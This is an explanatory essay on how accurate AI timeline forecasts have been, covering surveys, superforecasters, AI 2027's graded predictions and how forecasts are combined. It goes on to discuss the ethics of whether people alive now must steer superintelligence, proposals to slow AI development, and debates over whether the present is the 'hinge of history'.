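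The forecasts about mathematics may turn out to be the least accurate. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for top journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI systems have since begun to solve famous open problems.

### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

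One result can't prove that the superforecasters' 2.3% was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. But the experts had given the outcome almost four times that probability, which is some evidence that knowing the field helped.

Superforecasters seem to have adjusted, since their median date for AGI on LEAP, the institute's newer panel, is slightly earlier than the experts'. LEAP is too new to have much of a track record. Its best test so far, the forecast of the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, has not formally resolved, but METR's measurement in May was already close to what both groups expected.

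The true figure may now be much higher. Estimates that Naam compares with real work imply an 80% horizon of roughly six to nine hours by the autumn, though they are extrapolated from a capability index and METR has not confirmed them. If they are right, AI has reached or nearly reached an eight-hour horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert expected that in 2030 and its median superforecaster in 2028.

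### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario made specific predictions about 2025, which its authors later graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario had predicted it would move. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised that estimate to about 75%.

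The errors went both ways:

| Measure | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading AI company | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

Forecasters in a separate survey made similar mistakes about 2025. They expected the best score on the same software test to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue, forecasting only about half the actual figure.

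The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo group related predictions together before averaging. If every prediction counts separately, the average pace for 2025 rises to 75% and the median to 84%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph the group had published, because the graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result.

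A slower pace postpones the later events. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take

21 / 0.65 = 32 months to 33 / 0.65 = 51 months,

which puts them between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the range would be about August 2027 to the end of 2028. That is roughly in line with Kokotajlo's median when he published, which was 2028.

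In the February grading, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research was one of the measures behind schedule. Using figures from METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculate that it is now five months ahead. Both results can be true, because the grading averaged many measures for 2025 and METR studied one company's recent progress. But a measure that can go from behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months is an unreliable basis for predicting a date.

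Kokotajlo also made earlier forecasts in "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI that he wrote in 2021. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the story's publication date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

### Company leaders' dates

Elon Musk made the clearest failed forecasts. In July 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. He later predicted that it would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Both deadlines have passed. At the end of 2025, AI systems were better than most people at some kinds of work and much worse at others.

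Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the software industry, though Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. His prediction was too early, but it was a better guide than assuming programmers would keep writing most code themselves. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about recent progress while superforecasters were much too pessimistic.

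Most leaders' dates for AGI, including Amodei's and Sam Altman's, have not come due.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated about next year's exam scores and badly calibrated about AGI. They also see no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers relative to skilled forecasters who know less about AI. They rank trends in computing power among the most reliable signals officials might use, and specific arrival dates among the least reliable.

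One reason is that people who forecast benchmark scores find out within months whether they were right and can adjust, while nobody has yet had that feedback on superintelligence. Even on ordinary questions, AI seems harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often such events had happened before. The site's forecasts beat the formula on the 56 AI questions, but by only about 70% as much as on all questions.

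The two tasks also require different knowledge. Two forecasters could both predict the 2026 time horizon to the minute and still disagree by years or decades about when superintelligence will arrive. One might think that AI with a one-year horizon could run a research program alone, while the other thinks that no horizon would be enough without better judgment. Their accuracy on the time horizon would give no reason to prefer either forecast of superintelligence.

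Near-term accuracy is still some evidence that a forecaster understands AI, since one who keeps being surprised by benchmark scores probably has a poor picture of how it works. But the 2016 survey respondents looked very accurate, and a similar group answering the same questions within six years did not.

Some forecasts may never be scored because they depend on conditions that may not hold. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and AI companies have already slowed a little. If there is a longer pause and no such system exists by the end of 2027, the forecasters can reasonably say that their condition wasn't met.

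### Why repeated revisions are a warning

A good forecaster should not be able to predict whether their forecast will rise or fall on average. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 but fully expects to say 40% next year, they should say 40% now.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives an unusually full history of two people's median dates for AGI. The earliest medians were reconstructed from related forecasts.

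| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Not recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would have been 1 in 32. He started with a late date partly because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased toward early ones, and he appears to have overcorrected.

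A run like this is only a warning sign, because revisions don't have to be equally likely in both directions. Suppose a forecaster at 30% thinks next year's news has a two-thirds chance of raising the figure to 36% and a one-third chance of cutting it to 18%. The weighted average is still 30%, so the forecaster is consistent, even though they think an upward revision is more likely than a downward one.

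Assuming the run would continue would also have been a mistake, because both men moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Metaculus users have changed course just as sharply. According to Alexander, their date for weakly general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, then slipped back by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It moved earlier again in April 2022, after Google published a paper that mostly confirmed an existing trend, but hardly changed after ChatGPT's release.

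Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift toward earlier dates a strong signal because it appears in surveys, prediction sites and models. The shift is good evidence that the old dates were too late, but weaker evidence that today's are still too late, since forecasters can see the pattern and may already have allowed for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November 2026 revisions came from people catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before.

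A poor forecasting record is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates. Alexander complains that people instead use it to shift the range toward the dates they already favored. People who expect AI to arrive late say forecasters fall for hype, and people who expect it soon say forecasters always underestimate progress. The record contains both mistakes, so neither group can use it to rule out the other's dates.

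### Combining forecasts that disagree

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to average their probabilities for each date. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Another gives it 10% by then and has a median of 2050. With equal weight, the combined chance by 2030 is

(80% + 10%) / 2 = 45%.

The table fills in the other years with invented figures.

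| Arrival of superintelligence | Early forecast | Late forecast | Combined | Combined, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 11.3% |
| 2031–2034 | 7% | 3% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 2035–2042 | 3% | 12% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| 2043–2050 | 2% | 25% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| After 2050, or never | 8% | 50% | 29% | — |

The combined forecast has one peak before 2031 and another in the 2040s. Its median is the end of 2034, but both forecasters think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in the early 2030s. A government that planned for 2034 would be too late if superintelligence arrived before 2031, and might waste money if it arrived in the 2040s. The government would do better to prepare for superintelligence within four years, with plans it can afford to maintain for several decades.

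Equal weights are only a starting point. Giving the early forecaster three-quarters of the weight raises the combined chance by 2030 to 62.5%, and giving them one-quarter lowers it to 27.5%. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which here gives 40% with equal weights. Past accuracy could justify unequal weights, but nobody has a track record of forecasting superintelligence, and a record of forecasting benchmarks is only a partial substitute.

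The forecasts also have to rest on the same assumptions. If the 80% figure is based on there being no deliberate slowdown, and allowing for one would lower it to 62%, the combined figure falls from 45% to 36%.

Counting the same evidence several times can distort the result even more. Nine forecasts of 80% and one of 10% average 73%. But if all nine rest mainly on METR's report about Anthropic, they are closer to a single forecast, and the combined figure should be much nearer to 45%, the average of 80% and 10%.

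## What does it mean to say that people alive now must steer superintelligence?

Even someone who knew exactly when superintelligence would arrive would still have to work out what to do about it. People who say that the present generation must steer it are also relying on claims about what it would do, how much of that anyone can change, and what people owe to others. They rarely list these claims, but the argument needs five premises:

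1. Superintelligence will probably arrive while people now alive can still act.
2. Its effects will be vast and lasting.
3. What people do now can change those effects for the better.
4. Later people will be worse placed to do so.
5. People in such a position have an obligation to act.

The argument needs all of them. If superintelligence is centuries away, there may be nothing useful to do yet. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The interview appears in *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book. If the effects are small or easy to reverse, people can build the system, see what goes wrong and fix it, as they do with most products.

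People alive now have no duty to steer superintelligence if nothing they do now would improve the outcome, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If later people will be better placed to steer it, which some philosophers think likely, it makes sense to leave the work to them. And if being well placed creates no obligation, steering superintelligence is admirable but optional, like giving a kidney to a stranger.

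### Does the argument need an early date?

LEAP's experts are among the more cautious forecasters, so their figures are a good test of the claim that people alive now must steer superintelligence. Their median answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Most people alive today can expect to live until then, since half are under about 31.

But AGI is an earlier milestone than superintelligence. AI Impacts respondents gave a 60% chance that AI would become vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI. Applying that to AGI gives a rough figure of at least 40% × 60% = 24% for superintelligence by 2080, when today's ten-year-olds will be 64. This figure is only a guide, because it combines forecasts from two groups of people about two different milestones.

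If these cautious figures are right, "probably" is too strong, but a defender of the argument can replace it with "there is a substantial chance that". Homeowners insure against fires they will very likely never have, and a one-in-four chance of something with vast and lasting effects is reason enough to prepare. The weaker premise is hard to deny, and it doesn't depend on anything happening in 2027.

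The demand to act this year depends on an early date. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a government that waits a year may lose all the time it had. If the crucial date is 2050, waiting a year uses up about 4% of the time and provides another year of evidence about what to do. But preparation that takes decades, such as building trust between rival governments, might be urgent even then.

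### Who makes the claim, and what do they ask for?

Bostrom calls steering AI toward good outcomes the "essential task of our age", a phrase Brundage highlights in a review of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that proving a theorem can wait, because doing it now mostly makes the proof available sooner and later people or machines may be better at such work, whereas an answer to a question about AI safety is useful only if it comes in time. He recommends fairly modest steps, such as analyzing strategy and building a group of capable people and donors who can respond to new information. He sets no deadline, and compares humanity to children playing with a bomb who have little idea when it will go off.

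Toby Ord (2020) makes a broader claim in *The Precipice*. He calls safeguarding humanity's future "the defining challenge of our time", but AI is only one of the threats he has in mind, along with nuclear war and engineered diseases. He says people must act now, and expects the period of testing to last the next few centuries. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, he asks what "only our generation or our children's generation" can do. His "now" covers even LEAP's later dates.

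The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a more specific demand on October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. Its one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories. The sentence doesn't include a date or specify who should enforce the ban. A paragraph published with the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) adds that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith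 Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026).

Employees of the AI companies asked for less in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text, which 1,224 people had signed, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could sign the letter without contradicting that forecast. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was too soft.

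Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His closing words are "I believe we owe it to humanity to try" (quoted in Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. He now argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He therefore wants to act in 2026 partly because action has become more useful, as well as because superintelligence is closer.

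Amodei wants to change how people build powerful AI, and how fast. In January he described humanity's passage to such power as "inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Under the 2025 statement, people might never build superintelligence, because the statement's two conditions might never be met.

Governments have accepted, at least on paper, a more general duty to later people. Under UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997), present generations are responsible for safeguarding the needs and interests of later ones and should strive to ensure that humankind continues. In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Neither declaration is legally binding or mentions superintelligence. A government could endorse both and still think that building superintelligence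 quickly was the best way to help future generations.

### What is the duty based on?

Longtermists appeal to the number of people who may live in the future. Bostrom (2011), in *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, says that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth, on average,

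1,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 million lives.

The philosopher William MacAskill adds in Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future* that harm is just as bad whenever it happens, and that future people can't vote or bargain to protect themselves.

A simpler basis for the duty is capacity. Someone who can easily pull a drowning child from a pond ought to do it, even if they didn't push the child in. Ord similarly writes of the responsibilities that come with humanity's unprecedented power. Cargill and John, who edited a collection of essays on longtermist philanthropy, say philanthropists have "the power, the opportunity, and the moral obligation" to protect posterity. On this view, the head of an AI company or a US senator has a much stronger duty than a subsistence farmer, who has almost none.

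Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology had given people power over the conditions of all later human life, and that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. He thought people should give more weight to bad predictions than to good ones when the two conflict. A duty not to put others in danger falls mainly on those who create the danger, in this case the developers and those who finance or authorize them. The danger to people alive now would be enough to justify this duty, without any view about trillions of future people.

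These views lead to different answers when a developer says that its rivals will build superintelligence anyway. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company that built it first would have a 10% chance. Someone who cares only about the outcome should want the careful company to go ahead. On Jonas's view, the careful company would still be gambling with everyone's lives, and its rival's greater recklessness wouldn't justify that.

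Amodei's defense of Anthropic is of the first kind. In November, he wrote that Anthropic's existence could reduce the overall risk from AI, partly because rivals copy its safety practices. He also promised that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. His argument needs evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's caution more than they speed up to compete with it.

A fourth approach treats the duty as a matter of fairness between generations. An online overview, also called *What We Owe the Future* (2026), describes how the political philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose society's rules without knowing which generation they would belong to. They would want rules that stopped each generation from using up what the next one needs. Presumably they would also object to an earlier generation taking large risks with everyone's future for its own benefit. But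 fairness also limits what the present generation has to give up. If a slowdown mostly benefited people in 2100, governments could borrow to fund some of the safety work, so that later taxpayers covered part of the cost.

### Can anyone have duties to people who may never exist?

Most of these arguments are affected by the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. Suppose governments delay superintelligence by ten years. People would take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times, so after a century or so almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have been born without the delay. Now suppose governments don't delay, and a woman in 2150 lives under a harsh regime run by AI, though her life is still worth living. She can't say that a delay would have made her better off, because with a delay she would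 never have existed.

Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. If either of two groups of the same size could exist, it is worse if the less happy group exists. Longtermists can easily accept this, since they already compare whole futures. This is harder for anyone who thinks that every wrong must have a victim, although even they could say that the woman has a right not to live under such a regime.

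Extinction raises a slightly different problem, because people who are never born can't complain. Ord took comfort in this thought when he was younger, according to a review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer objects that the book doesn't fully explain why people today should make sacrifices for people who won't exist without them.

Much of this matters less for superintelligence than it first appears to. If superintelligence arrives by 2050 and something goes badly wrong, most of the first victims will be people alive today, who already have identities and interests. Counting only them still gives a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that could kill more than eight billion people. But it also makes delay worse, because many of them would die before the benefits arrived. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. LEAP's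 panel has forecast how rapid AI progress could affect health, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible gains. Bostrom noted in 2014 that someone who cares only about people who already exist has a reason to want superintelligence sooner. An elderly person with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a much higher risk than a longtermist would.

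### How much must people give up, and who has to do it?

If a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth a million lives, the duty to reduce risk has no obvious limit. One member of the *Superintelligence* reading group asked whether the violinists on the *Titanic* should have stopped playing and tried to save more people. By the same reasoning, teachers and nurses ought to leave their jobs if they could do anything to make AI safer. Many philosophers take such conclusions as a sign that the theory is too demanding, and think people may give extra weight to their own families and projects.

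The burden would be small if everyone shared it. The world's annual output is roughly $120 trillion, so spending 0.1% of it on making AI safe would come to $120 billion a year, or about $15 per person. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone else did their part. By that standard, the nurse doesn't have to make up for other people's inaction. But it would be a poor excuse for a developer, whose duty not to endanger others doesn't shrink because another company ignores it.

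A generation can't sign a treaty or appear in court, so people and institutions have to carry out any duty it has. One company acting alone may achieve little, because each has a reason to race whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in this position. According to a Bloomberg report that Devor cites, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was open to slowing down but he worried competitors would not want to coordinate.

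The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers who could stop an assault only by acting together can be to blame for failing to organize. If she is right, the first duty of people who can't steer superintelligence individually is to set up something that can. In their letter, the employees request roughly this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, said that people should decide the pace of progress through democratic processes, and that this would be impossible unless companies told the public more about what they were doing.

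So far, the people who could organize a slowdown have mostly asked one another to do it. The employees asked the US government. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pace among themselves. Amodei replied, in effect, that companies would need the government's help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. As a small start, the US and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

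No one represents future people at these meetings. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023), a policy paper written before the UN's declaration, proposed giving them an official voice within the UN system. Nobody can ask future people what they want, but a representative could at least raise questions on their behalf.

### Would steering impose today's values on later people?

Suppose a British company had built an obedient superintelligence in 1850 and made its founders' values permanent. Women might still be unable to vote, and sex between men might still be a crime. People in 2026 probably have moral blind spots too. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) mentions the billions of animals in the meat industry as one possible example. If later generations would see such things differently, the present generation seems to have no right to settle the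 question for them.

One reply is that leaving superintelligence unsteered would also constrain later people. Its behavior would depend on its developer's choices or on accidents of training. If the effects are lasting, someone's decisions now will limit what later people can do, and a decision with wide public involvement is at least less arbitrary than one company's.

Defenders of steering can also aim to keep choices open. Ord proposes making humanity safe first, then taking a long time to work out what kind of future would be best before anyone does something irreversible. In its declaration, UNESCO similarly asks present generations to do what they can to leave later ones free to choose their own political, economic and social systems.

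But not everyone values keeping choices open. Steve Fuller, a sociologist, complains in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Someone who would welcome the radical changes superintelligence might bring could think that decades of caution would impose nervous people's values on everyone else. An institution powerful enough to prevent every irreversible choice might also be very hard to remove.

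Passing on values also has some merit. In *What We Owe the Past*, akrolsmir points out that people in the past were about as intelligent as people now and had similar hopes, so dismissing their wishes as backward is too easy. Parents and lawmakers shape later people's values all the time, but children can reject what their parents taught them, and a legislature can repeal an old law.

The objection is therefore much stronger against steering that leaves later people little to decide. A superintelligence trained to enforce one moral code, and to stop anyone from changing it, would leave them almost nothing to decide, even if most people alive in 2026 had voted for the code. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that delays superintelligence for five years and then expires unless governments renew it, because later people could still decide almost everything.

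## Is the present an unusually influential time?

It would be easiest to defend the view that people alive now have a special duty to steer superintelligence if they had more influence over the future than anyone else ever will. Derek Parfit came close to claiming that they do. In 1984 he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In 2011, in the second volume of *On What Matters*, he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that if people acted wisely in the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he suggested that this might even be the most critical period in the history of the universe, since there may be no intelligent life anywhere else.

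Parfit asserted all this in passing and never argued for it at length. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tries to make the claim precise and concludes that it is probably false.

### What counts as influence?

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it.

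On this definition, influence depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. Suppose a hunter-gatherer could have changed the course of human history by walking east instead of west, but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have used the opportunity on purpose.

MacAskill then tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. This claim is stronger than Parfit's, which covered the next few centuries. Someone who expects the decisive events around 2300 could accept Parfit's claim and reject this one.

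### The base-rate argument

MacAskill starts with what someone should believe before looking at any evidence about nuclear weapons or AI. He gave the simplest version in a blog post, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He supposed that civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which is 10 billion centuries. The expected number of centuries to come is then at least

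0.01% × 10 billion = 1 million.

If each of a million centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this century has a one in a million chance. This starting probability is called a prior.

Evidence changes a prior according to how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Statisticians call that ratio the Bayes factor, and the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor.

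The prior odds that this is the most influential century are 1 to 999,999. To raise the probability to 50%, the evidence must be about a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

MacAskill doubts that anyone has evidence nearly that strong. He assumes that people living at the hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, but people at other times might see convincing signs too. If people had mistakenly seen such signs in just one of the past 100 centuries, the false-alarm rate would be 1% and the Bayes factor would be 100. He considers this generous, because the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars could all have looked decisive at the time. A Bayes factor of 100 raises a prior probability of one in a million to about one in 10,000.

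He also thinks such a low prior is a reason to distrust arguments that the present is unusually influential. If someone deals a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, the pack probably wasn't shuffled. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history has probably made a mistake, perhaps because the events of one's own time always seem important. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, told him that his chance to unite China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The dynasty fell about 15 years after uniting China, but the country kept returning to the imperial system Qin founded for the next two thousand years, so Li Si wasn't entirely wrong.

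### Does the prior have to be so low?

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Toby Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior that low, but thought MacAskill had chosen the wrong prior. Some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct in the 22nd century, nothing can decide its future in the 23rd. Early centuries are therefore more likely than late ones to contain the decisive event.

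Ord's model uses a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose a decisive event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and every value of that chance from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible at first. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1 / (*n* + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a variant that gives extra weight to very high and very low chances, which lowers the chance to 1 in 4,000.

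He also thinks it is better to count people than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Counting this century as a twentieth of human history raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred variant.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, which builds on Ord's argument, explains why the choice matters. Asteroids strike at random over calendar time, so someone who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has a 0.03% chance of being alive for the biggest strike. But people have to invent new weapons, so these were far more likely to appear in the 20th century than in the century that began in 184,500 BC.

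The table shows how much the choice of prior changes the conclusion. MacAskill attributes a Bayes factor of about 3 to a single randomized trial whose result is barely statistically significant.

| Prior | Starting probability | With a Bayes factor of 3 | With a Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each of a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% | About 1,000,000 |
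| Declining, counted in centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 5% | About 2,000 |
| Declining, counted in people (Ord's preferred variant) | 1 in 40 | 7% | 72% | 39 |
| Declining, counted in people (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 19 |

The same evidence can leave the hypothesis almost certainly false or make it very likely true, depending on the prior. But the rows don't describe exactly the same hypothesis. Ord's prior is for a decisive event, such as extinction or lock-in, while MacAskill's is for the century in which people can do the most good. A decisive event that nobody could influence would count under Ord's prior but not under MacAskill's.

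MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under the rule, the first human would have had to think they had a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength if the total population were known, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. That seems right, but MacAskill's better objection was that the answer depends on when the count starts. Starting with the first mammals gives a much lower figure than starting with the first computers.

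Ord's prior also predicts the past badly. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event is 1 in 2,001. Counting people instead of centuries raises the chance to about 1 in 20, which is still low.

This weakens another of Ord's points, that someone who is merely unsure which prior to use can't dismiss the hypothesis. If that person gives 10% weight to Ord's 5% and 90% to MacAskill's one in a million, their combined prior is 0.5%, and a Bayes factor of 100 raises it to 33%. But if they give Ord's model 10% weight at the start of human history, the long wait since then cuts that weight to about 0.6%, and the same Bayes factor gives only about 3%. Because the answer depends so heavily on the starting assumptions, priors alone can't show whether the present is the hinge of history.

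### Is it more surprising to be influential or to be early?

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that most of the surprise in MacAskill's argument comes from how early in history people now live. Suppose a trillion trillion people will eventually live, a figure MacAskill uses. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is then one in 10 trillion, yet people alive today seem to be that early. If about a tenth of everyone so far is alive now, being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among those first 100 billion. Someone who believes humanity has a vast future has therefore already accepted nearly all of the improbability.

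Shlegeris also gives ordinary reasons to expect early times to matter more. One disaster could wipe out a small population on a single planet but is unlikely to destroy all the settlements around distant stars. He thinks people who insist on the low prior should doubt that humanity is early. In that case, either the future will be short or people today are living in a simulation of the past.

MacAskill agrees that living on a single planet makes the present unusual, and he considers rapid economic growth the best evidence for the hypothesis. Growth of even 2% a year can't last for 10,000 years, because there would then be 10¹⁹ economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. But the same evidence would support any of the next few centuries about equally. If there is a 10% chance, spread evenly, that the most influential time falls within a particular 10,000 years of fast growth,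 each century has a 0.1% chance of containing it. In 2019 MacAskill put his own probability for this century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill discusses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live. If people knew it was true, they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, but Parfit's point was that survival is uncertain.

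Mogensen suggests saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This changes the arithmetic, because the prior becomes the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people or centuries, and not 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose there is a 99.99% chance that civilization lasts 100 centuries and a 0.01% chance that it lasts 10 billion. The expected number is still about a million centuries, but the chance of being in the most influential one is

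99.99% × 1/100 + 0.01% × 1/10 billion = about 1%.

That is 10,000 times one in a million. But almost all of it comes from futures in which civilization does not last long. People who are confident that humanity will survive and fill the galaxy still have to explain why they would be living at its decisive moment, and Shlegeris's reply helps them more than Mogensen's does.

### Has influence been rising?

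MacAskill's inductive argument doesn't depend on a prior. He thinks a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the long-run future should have passed their money on to people today instead of trying to improve it directly. Such a person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. They knew nothing about the threat from asteroids and couldn't have deflected one.

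He makes a similar case for 1920 and 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers did little serious work on the ethics of creating future people before Parfit's 1984 book. If influence has risen mainly because people have learned more, and they keep learning, later people should be even more influential.

Mogensen finds it odd that influence would rise over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. He thinks MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing explains this, but he finds the distinction unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a society's values through religion as direct spending. Calling any spending aimed at the distant future an investment would be natural, but then nearly everything a longtermist wants to do would be one.

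Even a clear distinction wouldn't settle when to spend. Suppose a dollar did one unit of good in 1900 and does ten now, whether it is spent directly or invested. Direct spending has become ten times as influential, but nobody has a reason to prefer saving. Mogensen also points out that the inductive argument implies that the present is the most influential time so far. By MacAskill's own base-rate reasoning, that should look suspicious too.

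The trend could also end abruptly if something decisive happens. If superintelligence settles the long-run future this century, later people won't be able to change it, even though they will be wiser. Extending the trend assumes that nothing of this kind will happen, and people who believe we live at the hinge of history dispute that assumption.

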